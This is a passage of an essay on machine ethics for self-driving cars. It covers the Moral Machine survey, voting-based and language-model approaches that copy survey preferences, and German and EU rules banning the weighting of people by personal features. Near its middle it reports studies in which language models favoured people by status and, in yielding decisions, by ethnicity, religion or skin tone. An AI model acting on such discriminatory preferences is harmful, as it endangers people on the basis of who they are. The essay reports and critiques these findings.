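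Bodenschatz and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with real losses. Students at a German university earned an average of €8.70 for a tedious task. Some then had to choose between cancelling one other participant's earnings, cancelling two others' earnings, and letting a computer decide at random. Of the 50 people whose decisions counted, 48 per cent cancelled one person's pay and 46 per cent left the decision to the computer. In a hypothetical version with 52 people, 34.6 per cent left it to the computer. The researchers concluded that people favour lotteries more when the consequences are real, but with about 50 people in each group, a gap of 11 points could easily be chance.

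To check whether people who toss a coin are just avoiding a decision, the researchers asked another 72 students to divide 100 points among the three possible decisions according to how moral each was. Half gave the most points to leaving it to chance, and 45.8 per cent to cancelling a single person's pay. Many students evidently saw the lottery as the right thing to do, although this does not prove that everyone who used it did so for that reason.

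None of these experiments involved status or fitness, and only one involved age. It asked 372 Americans which of two Covid patients a hospital algorithm should save, a 50-year-old with a 75 per cent chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85 per cent chance. Just over half (51.1 per cent) wanted a random choice, 32.0 per cent saved the older patient and 16.9 per cent the younger one. The nine-year age difference mattered little here compared with the ten-point difference in survival, and we can't infer from so small an age gap how people would choose between children and pensioners. Older participants in the American surveys wanted a random choice somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.25), so a sample's average age may affect how impartial its answers look. The average age was 37 in the study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman.

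### Status, fitness and age compared

The table sets the two surveys in which the third answer did not hide the killing beside the Moral Machine's sliders.

| Feature | Wanted the car to ignore it (reworded question, 843 people) | Chose an impartial rule (102 people) | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not tested | Equal |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal |
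| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favours the young |

Few people still favour those of high status when they can choose to express no preference. The 73.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because some participants may have saved the doctor for the sake of future patients rather than for the doctor's status. The Moral Machine's own visitors also corrected themselves most clearly on status. All three methods support the same conclusion despite their different flaws.

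The answer for fitness is similar, but there is less evidence for it. The 88.8 per cent comes from one question put to one American online panel, and the experiment with concrete rules left fitness out. But the preference to be explained away was also weaker. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give its worldwide AMCE as 0.16, against 0.35 for status, and when visitors could set the weight themselves, the most common choice was to give fitness no weight.

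How many people would favour the young depends on the alternative they are offered. The share who would have a car save the young was 22.2 per cent when the alternative was equal treatment, 38.8 per cent when it was a decision made without considering age, and 58.8 per cent when it was a specific rule that would sometimes kill the child. Hardly anyone in any version wanted to save the old first. The disagreement is between people who would favour the young and people who would ignore age, and no survey so far has shown which group is larger.

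These answers can also hardly be called reflective. A third option lets people express a view they may already have held, but nobody in these studies heard the arguments on each side or answered again a week later. The slider answers came closest, but people gave them in a minute or two at the end of a game.

Bigman and Gray sampled only Americans and Britons and acknowledged that ethical preferences may differ elsewhere. The fact that a majority of Americans chose to ignore status is poor evidence of what people would choose in the Southern cluster, where the preference for sparing executives was strongest.

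## Building machines that copy the survey answers

Before Bigman and Gray let people answer that a car should ignore age or status, other researchers had turned the Moral Machine's forced choices into a program that could choose a victim. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argued that because ethicists have debated the right principles for centuries without agreeing, a machine could fall back on what the public would vote for. There is no time to poll a million people before a crash, so the program learns in advance how each of them would vote.

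### From answers to a rule for choosing

The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each. They described every possible outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the victims of each character type, such as female doctors or large men. The other three give the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. For each visitor, the program looks for the 23 weights that best explain the visitor's choices, using this model:

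P(voter i prefers outcome x to outcome z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Here βᵢ is the voter's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent, 0.4 becomes about 66 per cent and 1 becomes 84 per cent.

The program then averages the 1.3 million lists of weights into one. In a crash, the car multiplies this average list by the numbers for each outcome it could still bring about, and chooses the outcome with the highest total. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, once the average stands in for the voters, all the common voting rules would accept the same outcome. To check how much the averaging loses, they compared the program's choice with the result of a ranked vote among the individual models in 3,000 random test cases. The two agreed 98.2 per cent of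 the time when the car had two options, and 95.1 per cent when it had ten.

This tests the average, and the individual models behind it are unreliable because 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 74.6 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged the problem and pointed to later work that reduces it by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each voter's weights.

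### Where status and fitness enter

Status affects the program's choices through its separate weights for executives and homeless people, and fitness affects them through its weights for athletes and large people. The program contains no instruction to favour executives.

If the average weights in the opening case are −1.0 for killing the male executive and −0.6 for killing the homeless man, the total for killing the homeless man is higher by 0.4, so the car kills him. The result is the same whichever man is in the car's lane, because none of the 23 numbers represents whether the car has to swerve.

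A voter with these weights would sacrifice the homeless man about 66 per cent of the time, but the program does so every time because it always picks the highest total. The difference is larger for fitness, where visitors from some countries spared the fitter side in only about 53 per cent of cases. A gap of 0.08 between two weights would produce that figure, and the program would then kill the large man whenever the two sides were otherwise the same.

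Noothigattu and colleagues admitted that using gender and profession to decide who lives "may be contentious". They meant the vote to apply only when there was no technical way out and no legal constraint dictated the choice. That order doesn't work for Rule 9, which forbids a reason for choosing but allows either outcome. After applying the rule, the program could still choose either man as the victim, so it would fall back on the vote, which takes status into account. To comply, engineers would have to change the weights themselves, for instance by giving all 18 human characters the same one.

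*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), a critique of using such dilemmas as benchmarks, notes that Awad had described the Moral Machine's purpose as purely descriptive, although he, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote the voting paper. That paper openly goes further, saying the data can serve "not just to understand people, but also to automate decisions". The team's later articles opposed giving engineers the results to code, which reads like a retreat from this position.

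### Why averaging keeps a shared bias

Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier argument that a machine built from many people's views could be morally better than any one of them, because individual mistakes wash out. This is true of mistakes that differ from person to person. Suppose that each voter's extra weight for executives has three parts:

extra weight of voter i = c + b + eᵢ

Here c is whatever extra weight an unprejudiced person would give, b is a bias that everyone shares, and eᵢ is the voter's own quirk, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The average is c + b plus the average quirk. If the quirks are typically about 1 in size, their average over 1.3 million voters is typically less than 0.001. Averaging does not reduce b, so adding voters only makes the estimate of c + b more precise.

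Carmen Ng and Gjergji Kasneci, in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, checked the Moral Machine's public data and found that the AMCEs for sparing high-status people and for sparing the young were above zero in all 130 countries. Neither preference is necessarily a bias, since c might be above zero too. But the average doesn't separate c from b, so someone has to judge each preference on other grounds before the program uses it.

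Like an AMCE, the average can favour executives even when most voters would save the homeless man, if the minority's preference is strong enough.

### Scoring a language model by its distance from the crowd

Most recent work skips the voters and asks language models, the programs behind chatbots, to judge the dilemmas. Kazuhiro Takemoto began this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), which describes the survey's preferences as "foundational to machine ethics". The method is to put thousands of dilemmas to a model in words, calculate its AMCEs as one would for people, and measure how far they are from the human ones:

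D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Each m is the model's AMCE for one of the nine factors, and each h is the human AMCE for the same factor. The formula gives the Euclidean distance between the two sets, which is straight-line distance extended to nine dimensions. A model whose AMCEs exactly match the human ones gets 0, and researchers call a smaller distance better alignment.

A model that ignores age, as Rule 9 requires, and matches people perfectly on everything else has an AMCE of 0 for age. The human AMCE for age is 0.49, so D = √(0.49²) = 0.49. Rule 9 also forbids the car to consider status, fitness and sex. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair give the worldwide figures for these three.

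| Feature the model ignores | Human AMCE | Added to D² |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.49 | 0.240 |
| Status | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Sex | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| All four | | 0.403 |

A model that obeys Rule 9 can get no closer to the human answers than 0.63 (the square root of 0.403), and that distance counts as misalignment in the score. Any model that gets closer must be giving weight to at least one of the four features.

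The distance measure also doesn't distinguish models that exaggerate a human preference from models that show less of it. A model with an AMCE of 0.98 for age would save the younger side 99 per cent of the time, and it would be as far from the human value of 0.49 as a model that ignored age.

### Model size and political personas

A model that followed Rule 9 and otherwise copied people would have been closer to the survey answers than three real models were. Kim and colleagues gave 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, all now old, and measured distances of 0.852, 1.015 and 1.225 respectively.

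The researchers then told each model to answer as a type of person, such as a man, a very religious person or someone with a PhD, and compared its answers with those of real respondents in that group. As "a progressive person", GPT-4o reversed its usual preference and favoured people of low status. Its distance rose to 1.160, the worst result for any of its 14 personas, although a single distance over nine factors doesn't show how much of the rise came from status. As a conservative, it favoured high status and its distance was 0.901. Real progressives and conservatives in the survey differed little in their answers, and both favoured high status, so the model seems to have exaggerated the political difference.

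The progressive persona broke Rule 9, since favouring a man because he is homeless also distinguishes people by personal features. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, personas tended to strengthen the preferences for fit and high-status people and weaken the preference for the young. Kim and colleagues treat the human answers as a target. They call decisions that differ from those answers misaligned, and warn that such shifts could create ethical risks.

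*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested whether larger models give answers closer to those of humans. It compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, but those that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. The distance from human answers was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21 per cent closer. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Reasoning at length also brought models closer, especially small ones.

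On this trend, a model at a distance of 1 would have to grow a hundredfold to reach 0.63. To get below 0.63, it would have to use age, status, fitness or sex. The paper analyzes total distances, and a model can reduce its total by matching people's answers about pets as well as their answers about executives. The trend is therefore not evidence that larger models give more or less weight to status, age or fitness.

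Takemoto is inconsistent about what the human answers are for. The paper's limitations section defines "alignment" as agreement with the survey, not with any universal moral standard. But the paper also recommends larger models for safety-critical uses because they offer "improved reliability", which makes sense only if machines ought to give the survey's answers.

### Following each country's preferences

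A single worldwide target also hides differences between countries, so Ng and Kasneci compared models with national profiles for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. Their dilemmas involved robots deciding whom to help first, rather than crashes. They collected 57,600 decisions from GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in the four countries' languages. In one dilemma about status, a homeless patient and a chief executive needed the same rehabilitation session, and in another, a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a new ticket. The study also covered age and group size, but not fitness.

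The models' choices about status were erratic. GPT-4o answered the rehabilitation dilemma 100 times under each of 16 combinations of language and prompt, and under nine of them it chose the homeless patient every time. In the ticket dilemma, it chose the celebrity every time under 14 of the 16. Across all the English dilemmas about status, DeepSeek R1 picked the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini about 90 per cent. The higher-status person was always the first option, so a habit of picking the first option could have inflated some of these figures, but it can't explain why GPT-4o chose the homeless patient so often.

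The models' choices about age also depended on the situation. In Chinese, they mostly chose to comfort a child before a grandparent. When only one person could get a welfare appointment, they leaned towards an older adult with chronic needs over an unemployed young adult, though this may have had more to do with need than with age.

Ng and Kasneci call their approach "descriptive pluralism, not moral prescription" and say that anti-discrimination law may override what a population prefers. Their categories are less neutral, because the best one, "calibrated", is for a model that leans the same way as the survey and leans harder in countries where the preference is stronger. They would class a robot that ignored status everywhere as "gradient erased", since it would treat all four countries alike apart from chance variation. The most effective remedy, describing the local tendency in the prompt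 along with examples, raised the share of status results that followed the countries' order from 31 to 81 per cent. That is an improvement only if a robot should give status more weight in Mexico than in Japan.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) returned to voting. They studied which options a society should permit at all, and tested voting rules on five datasets, including the Moral Machine. For that dataset, the voters were 137 countries, each with 24 weights fitted to its visitors' answers. In each of 60 elections, the countries judged 100 policies, each a random list of 24 numbers. A policy suited a country to the extent that its numbers matched the country's weights. In half of the elections, each country approved the 20, 30 or 40 per cent of policies that suited it best.

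Every election had at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. This would almost never happen if the countries had approved policies independently, so their weights must be very similar. The countries judged each policy as a whole, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that they all approved of how the policy treats status, age or fitness in particular. And if every country gives some weight to status, a policy becomes more attractive to all of them if it also gives status some weight.

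Some of the voting rules protect minorities by letting a group of voters with a common objection block a share of the policies proportional to its size. But these minorities are groups of countries, so homeless people, who live in all 137, can't block anything. Dong and colleagues hold that a decision's legitimacy rests on how well it represents the people it affects, so they treat the survey answers as more than a description. However, they use the answers only to decide which policies are permissible.

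### Predicting people, following a principle and avoiding bias

A model can also learn what people would answer without acting on it. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of a group's answers on 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant one no better than assuming that people choose every answer equally often. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 across all the datasets. Human answers are the right standard here because the task is to predict them, and a model can correctly predict that most respondents will save the executive without recommending that choice.

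Designers can also train a model on a stated principle. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions to economic games. One version was trained to maximize its own payoff, and the other to weigh what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions then endorsed self-driving cars that save the most lives. When family members were among the passengers, the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell, while the other version's answers stayed the same. These dilemmas were about numbers and family rather than status, age or fitness, but the study shows that designers can choose a principle and then test whether the model follows it.

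Personal features can still influence a car's decisions when the survey is left out of its design. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tested whether language models, including some that process images, would have a car give way to pedestrians in ordinary traffic. Age, disability, socio-economic status, ethnicity, religion and skin tone all influenced the decisions, in ways that differed between models. The paper treats all these influences as problems of fairness and safety, including those that match the habits of human drivers. Under the distance score, by contrast, a model does better as it favours high-status people more strongly, until its AMCE for status reaches 0.35.

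## The German rule against distinctions by personal features

A self-driving car that copied the Moral Machine's answers would break German and EU law. The ban on distinctions by personal features began as a single sentence in Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission, which finished its work in June 2017, more than a year before Awad and colleagues published the survey's results. The commission argued from the German constitution, so the strength of its argument doesn't depend on which preferences the survey found.

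### Who wrote the rule

The commission's 14 members included two executives at Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's automobile club and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. Judging by their posts, no member represented pedestrians, older people, disabled people or homeless people.

The members divided the subject among five working groups. Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law, led the group on unavoidable harm. The full commission met five times at the transport ministry in Berlin and took test drives in experimental cars. In January 2017 it heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemmas. The members published 20 rules about nine months after their first meeting. Luetge, a member of the commission, notes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that hardly any country had drawn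 up a broad ethics code for such cars before regulating them.

### What Rule 9 forbids and allows

The first of Rule 9's four sentences forbids any distinction by personal features in "unavoidable accident situations". A car may not favour a child over an old woman, or the reverse. The ban applies only once an accident is unavoidable, so it does not stop a car from slowing down near a school.

The rule's bracketed list covers fitness under "physical or mental constitution" but does not mention status. Even so, a carmaker probably could not favour executives, because the rule bans "any" distinction by personal features. Skin colour and religion are missing from the list too, and nobody supposes that the commission meant to let cars sort people by those. The federal government also treated the list as a set of examples when it turned the rule into law. In its reasons for the bill, the Bundesregierung's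 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), it put *etwa* ("such as") in front of the same features. The commission may simply have listed what a camera could one day estimate from a person's outline, which is much harder for a job or a bank balance.

The second sentence of the rule forbids anyone to "offset victims against one another". A program would do this if it treated one death as acceptable because it saved five people. Yet under the third sentence, general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The two sentences are in tension because the easiest way to reduce the number of injuries in a crash is often to hit the smaller group.

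The fourth sentence protects people who have no part in creating traffic risks. Passengers help create those risks, so a car may not sacrifice a bystander to save its passenger. But the commission also held that nobody can oblige passengers to give up their lives for others, and that their protection does not automatically come second. Both principles are hard to respect in one of the commission's own examples, where a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and must either drive into them or go over the cliff. If the children count as uninvolved, the car may not sacrifice them, but if the passenger owes them no sacrifice, it is hard to see how the software may choose the cliff.

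The executive and the homeless man are both pedestrians, so the fourth sentence treats them alike. Only the first sentence rules out choosing between them by status.

### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

The German constitution, the Basic Law, opens with the statement that human dignity is inviolable. The commission treated this as a rights constraint but noted that a modern constitutional state rarely forbids anything absolutely.

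The commission's main authority for applying this to car crashes was the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006 on the Aviation Security Act. The act would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon. The court held that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, because doing so would reduce the passengers to mere instruments for rescuing others and deny that they are persons in their own right. The commission acknowledged that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, but said that lawmakers should observe it.

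The judgment supports the ban on offsetting victims much more directly than the ban on personal features. It concerned the people aboard a plane and a larger number on the ground, and nobody proposed saving either group because its members were younger or fitter. The heading of the commission's section on dignity includes the words "No selection of humans", but its text deals only with numbers of people.

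The idea of equal dignity can supply the missing argument. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), written by an expert group for the European Commission, describes dignity as the basis of the equality of all human beings. If everyone has the same dignity, it can't depend on age, health or job. A program that gives one person's life more weight than another's because of such a feature treats the first person as worth more, and so denies the second person's equal dignity.

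The claim that extra weight always expresses a view about worth is disputable. Someone who would save a child before a pensioner may think that both are worth the same but that the child has had less of life. It is harder to find a comparable explanation for saving an executive because he is an executive. The argument from dignity is therefore stronger against distinctions by status than against distinctions by age.

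### The argument from equal prior risk

If the state may not sacrifice a few airline passengers to save a crowd, it seems that a car may not hit one pedestrian to save five. The commission replied that software is different because engineers write it before anyone knows who will be in the crash. Its argument runs as follows, although it left the fourth step unstated:

1. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims of a future crash will be.
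2. Software that minimizes the number of victims lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure".
3. At that time, the software is therefore in everyone's interest, including the people it will later kill.
4. A rule that served someone's own interest does not treat that person as a mere instrument for saving others.
5. Such software therefore does not violate human dignity.

The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few recipients, but nobody knows in advance which ones, and everyone benefits from a lower risk of infection.

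The second step is the condition of *equal prior risk*. Suppose six people walk along a road every day, five in one lane and one in the other, and chance decides who walks alone. A car with failed brakes is equally likely to be heading for either lane. If it always stays in its lane, it kills five people half the time and one person the other half, or three on average, so each walker has a 50 per cent chance of dying. If it always steers towards the lone walker, it kills one person, and each walker's risk falls by 33 percentage points to one in six, or about 17 per cent.

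Suppose the executive is in one lane and the homeless man is in the other, and the car is again equally likely to be heading for either. If the car stays in its lane, each man has a 50 per cent chance of dying. If it always spares the executive, his risk falls to zero and the homeless man's rises to 100 per cent. One man dies either way, so the software saves no lives and only shifts the executive's risk onto the homeless man.

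The argument fails at its first step in this case because everybody knows in advance which kind of person the software will sacrifice, even if nobody knows the victim's name. The homeless man can tell that the rule is bad for him on the day the engineers write it. People whose weight is unlikely to change much can tell the same about a rule that favours athletes over them. Age is less clear, because every old person was once young and could have benefited from a rule that favours the young. But people who are already old when the cars arrive have missed that benefit, so such a rule only adds to their risk.

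The words "in equal measure" exclude software that makes everyone safer but protects some people more than others. Suppose that human drivers expose the executive and the homeless man each to a yearly risk of 10 in a million. Neutral software would cut this to 4 for each of them, and software that favours executives would cut it to 3 for the executive and 5 for the homeless man. Both programs make both men safer than they are today, so the one that favours executives would be allowed if the rule required only that everyone's risk fall.

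The same requirement is a problem for software that counts lives. In the example of the six walkers, chance decided who walked alone. If the same person always walks alone, a car that steers towards the smaller group raises that person's risk from 50 to 100 per cent and lowers everyone else's to zero. In reality, some people walk alone more often than others. Counting lives meets the commission's condition exactly only if everyone is equally likely to be in the larger group. The commission offered no data on how far real traffic departs from this.

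The fourth step also has a problem, because the argument seems to justify shooting down the plane as well. When parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane and who would be on the ground. A law that reduced total deaths might have been in most people's interest then, but the court still struck down the permission to shoot. A defender of the commission can reply that an official who orders a plane shot down is deciding about particular people, while the engineer decides before anyone is in danger. But a law could also set out in advance exactly when to shoot.

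### Where the members disagreed

The commission evidently saw that its argument might lead to the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, because it refused to draw that conclusion in the next paragraph. It called any killing by an autonomous vehicle "wrong without exception" and described the individual as "sacrosanct". It said that nobody has a duty of solidarity to die for others, even if there is no other way to save them.

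The next paragraph allows for a possible exception. If several lives are already in immediate danger, it may be reasonable to demand the course that kills the fewest people. One example is the mother and child who will both die unless the car swerves towards one of them. Both were already in the car's path, so neither would be dying for someone who was safe to begin with. The members could not fully agree on this point and recommended further study.

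They also explained why the excuse that courts may grant a human driver does not carry over to software. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that the driver was not to blame. The criminal lawyer Hans Welzel discussed a similar case in 1951, in which a railway official diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train and kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. A judge can reach such a verdict afterwards by considering the pressure that one person was under, whereas a programmer works in advance and under no such pressure.

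Even if every killing by a car is a wrong, on the commission's view a company may sell software that will foreseeably kill some people, provided it has made the software as safe as it reasonably can. The commission compared this to airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every reasonable precaution.

### From Rule 9 into German and EU law

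Since Germany passed its law on autonomous driving in 2021, Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one human life or another, the system may not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics. The federal government said that it wanted to take up the commission's findings, and that any such provision had to respect both human dignity and the right to life.

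The statute is broader than Rule 9 in one respect. The commission's rule covers unavoidable accidents, while the statute covers the unavoidable *Gefährdung* (endangerment) of human lives. Rule 9 probably does not apply to the planner that weighs a 2 per cent risk to the executive against a 3 per cent risk to the homeless man. But that car can't avoid endangering one of them, so the statute seems to forbid the programmer from giving the executive double weight.

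A manufacturer must formally declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that its car meets these requirements before the authority will license it. The declaration would be difficult to check after a crash, because the bill listed 13 kinds of data for cars to store, including position, speed and software version, but not how the car had classified the people around it. Investigators would have to examine the program itself to find out whether it had used someone's age.

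A European group of 14 independent experts worked on the question from June 2019 to June 2020 and published non-binding recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group's chair, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the Moral Machine researchers. The group acknowledged the ban on using factors such as age and gender, which the German commission and a later task force had already supported, then turned to how cars spread risk in ordinary driving.

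In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, Santoni de Sio (2021), the expert group's rapporteur, explains the group's reasoning. The experts thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They were willing to call the car's behaviour ethical if it resulted from a continuous distribution of risk that aimed at safer roads and equality between kinds of road user. But they added that no person or group should suffer discrimination by design, whether explicit or implicit. The word "implicit" goes further than Rule 9, because it could cover indirect discrimination.

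The binding EU rule, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), came two years later and is closer to the German text. It sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. When a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, point 2.1.1.1 of its Annex II forbids "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The regulation does not list characteristics, so nobody can argue that it leaves out status. Like the German statute, it refers to risk rather than to accidents.

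| | Rule 9 (2017) | German law (2021–22) | EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting people by personal features | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Offsetting victims against one another | Forbidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reducing harm overall | May be justifiable | Required | Required |
| People outside the car | Those involved in traffic risks may not sacrifice the uninvolved | May not rank below passengers | May not rank below passengers |

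The German provision on people outside the car is in a decree that followed the statute, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The ministry was responding to a Mercedes representative, who had said the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several definitions and added an annex on automated valet parking, but it left the EU ban in Annex II unchanged. It also prepared the way for unlimited sales of cars with automated parking, which had been capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking themselves and must avoid all collisions with people in their path, so the first mass-produced cars subject to the ban are among the least likely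 to face a situation where it matters.

The ban is far from standard outside the EU. American states regulated driverless cars early, but in the early 2020s neither they nor the federal government had any rule on whom a car should spare. Arizona's 2021 law, for example, requires a car to reach a condition of minimal risk if its driving system fails, but does not deal with dilemmas. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. Approval under that regulation does not necessarily mean that a car complies with the EU's ban.

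### The dilemmas that the law leaves open

German lawmakers adopted the first of Rule 9's four sentences almost whole and dropped the second. Kirchmair, a legal scholar who worked with Paulo and Bigman on the impartiality experiments, thinks the lawmakers left out the most important question. The statute does not settle whether a car with failed brakes that is heading for five people should swerve towards one. One manufacturer could program its cars to stay in their lane and another could have them swerve, and both could claim to be reducing harm in general. Kirchmair objects that private companies would then be deciding who lives and who dies.

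In its reasons for the bill, the federal government argued that a detailed list would always have gaps because lawmakers can't foresee every dilemma, and that a general framework for programmers was more suitable. But a rule about numbers doesn't require a list of cases. The Ethics Commission had already adopted a simple general rule that cars should damage property rather than injure people, while admitting that this could go badly wrong if the property was an oil tanker or part of a city's power grid. It accepted the rule because it would work in most cases and engineers could implement it. A rule to save the larger group could be defended on the same grounds. The real obstacle was that the commission's members disagreed about whether such a rule was permissible.

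Kirchmair believes that cars may be allowed to save the larger group, at least outside Germany. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, so a state that forbids cars to do this also has to justify the resulting deaths. He considers shooting down a hijacked plane a poor comparison, because it means certain death for the passengers, while a car usually chooses between different probabilities of injury. He finds some support in a case about the siege of a Moscow theatre, where security forces used gas that endangered both hostages and terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights found that using the gas did not violate the right to life, and the decisive factor was that the hostages had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes, however, that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas a pedestrian in the next lane gains nothing when a car swerves.

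His criticism matters much more when the groups differ in size than when people differ only in personal features. When the executive and the homeless man are each alone, it makes little difference to fairness whether a manufacturer chooses lane-keeping or a lottery, because neither man's status puts him at a disadvantage. When the groups differ in size, as in the six walkers example, the manufacturer's choice affects how many people die.

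### Counting people without ranking them

It may seem inconsistent to let a car count people while forbidding it to compare them. The rule the car follows can be written as a formula. For each path it could take, software that minimizes harm adds up

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

and chooses the path with the lowest total. Here each p is one person's probability of being killed and each w is the weight that the software gives to that person's life. A program that copied the Moral Machine would give executives a higher w than homeless people. The German and EU rules require the same w for everyone, and the total is then simply proportional to the expected number of deaths. The car still prefers to endanger one person rather than five, but only because five is more than one. In this sense, counting people is what remains of harm reduction once the ranking has gone.

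Someone who takes the word "sacrosanct" literally will object that lives can't be added up at all, even with equal weights. This is a serious objection to the third sentence of Rule 9, which allows programming that reduces the number of injuries. One way to meet it is to let the car count only people already in danger, and never steer towards someone who is safe. Kirchmair would instead let the car count everyone, and would drop the ban on offsetting. The ban on distinctions by personal features is compatible with both solutions, and with a refusal to count at all.

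An inconsistency that is harder to resolve concerns p, the probability of death. Suppose that a collision at a certain speed kills a robust adult in 10 per cent of cases and a frail one in 30 per cent. Software that minimizes expected deaths will steer towards the robust adult even if it gives both lives the same weight. It then selects whom to hit by physical constitution, which Rule 9 explicitly forbids. Software that assumes the same risk for everyone and keeps to its lane complies with the rule. But if it is heading for each person equally often, it will kill about 20 people in 100 such crashes instead of 10.

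A carmaker could argue that the statute forbids only weighting people unequally, and that it may still estimate injuries as accurately as it can. The EU regulation somewhat supports this argument, because it also requires carmakers to take road users' vulnerability into account. German courts have faced a related conflict over the allocation of intensive-care beds.

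## Vulnerability, helmets and jaywalking: what a car may still take into account

EU law forbids a car to weight people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid putting someone's life at risk. The annex containing this ban also says that the car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash should take into account the "vulnerability of road users involved". If "vulnerability" means frailty, a carmaker has to consider a personal characteristic that the ban forbids it to weigh.

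A narrower reading of vulnerability removes most of the conflict. None of the 35 definitions in the European Commission's 2022 regulation covers vulnerability, but the annex gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users. On this reading, vulnerability depends on how someone is travelling. An executive is vulnerable while he crosses the street and much less so once he gets into his car. Suppose a car must hit either a pedestrian, who would have a 30 per cent chance of dying, or the side of another car, whose driver would have a 2 per cent chance. It can choose the other car without knowing anyone's age or health.

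The expert group that advised the Commission in 2020 had a similar idea. Santoni de Sio explains that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists so that these people are as safe as other road users, but no safer.

The two clauses also differ in force. The car "shall not" weight people by personal characteristics, whereas its strategy only "should" reflect their vulnerability, so the ban has the stronger claim to priority if a carmaker can't satisfy both. Official guidance in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains how authorities should test cars for approval, but it doesn't interpret the section that contains both clauses.

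### Slowing down near children

A car that passes adults at 50 km/h but slows to 30 when it detects children on the pavement treats people differently by age. Hardly anyone would object, because the passengers lose only a few seconds and everyone else on the street is safer too. In an unavoidable crash, however, the car can spare the child only by hitting someone else.

The reason for slowing down is also different. A car has reason to slow near children because they move unpredictably, and it has the same reason to slow near a drunk adult swaying at the kerb. If the car slows for both, it is using age only as a clue to what someone may do next. The regulation requires "anticipatory behaviour" around pedestrians and cyclists in its section on ordinary traffic, and puts the ban in a separate section on emergencies.

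Timing alone is an imperfect guide, however, because a precaution that protects one person can endanger another. Suppose a car moves half a metre away from a child on its right, towards a cyclist on its left. If the child's risk of dying falls from 6 to 2 in a million and the cyclist's rises from 1 to 3, the total falls from 7 to 5, and a car programmed to weigh both lives equally should move over. If the cyclist's risk rises to 6 instead, the total rises to 8. A car that still moves over is giving the child's life more weight than the cyclist's, and is therefore already selecting a victim, even though a crash remains very unlikely.

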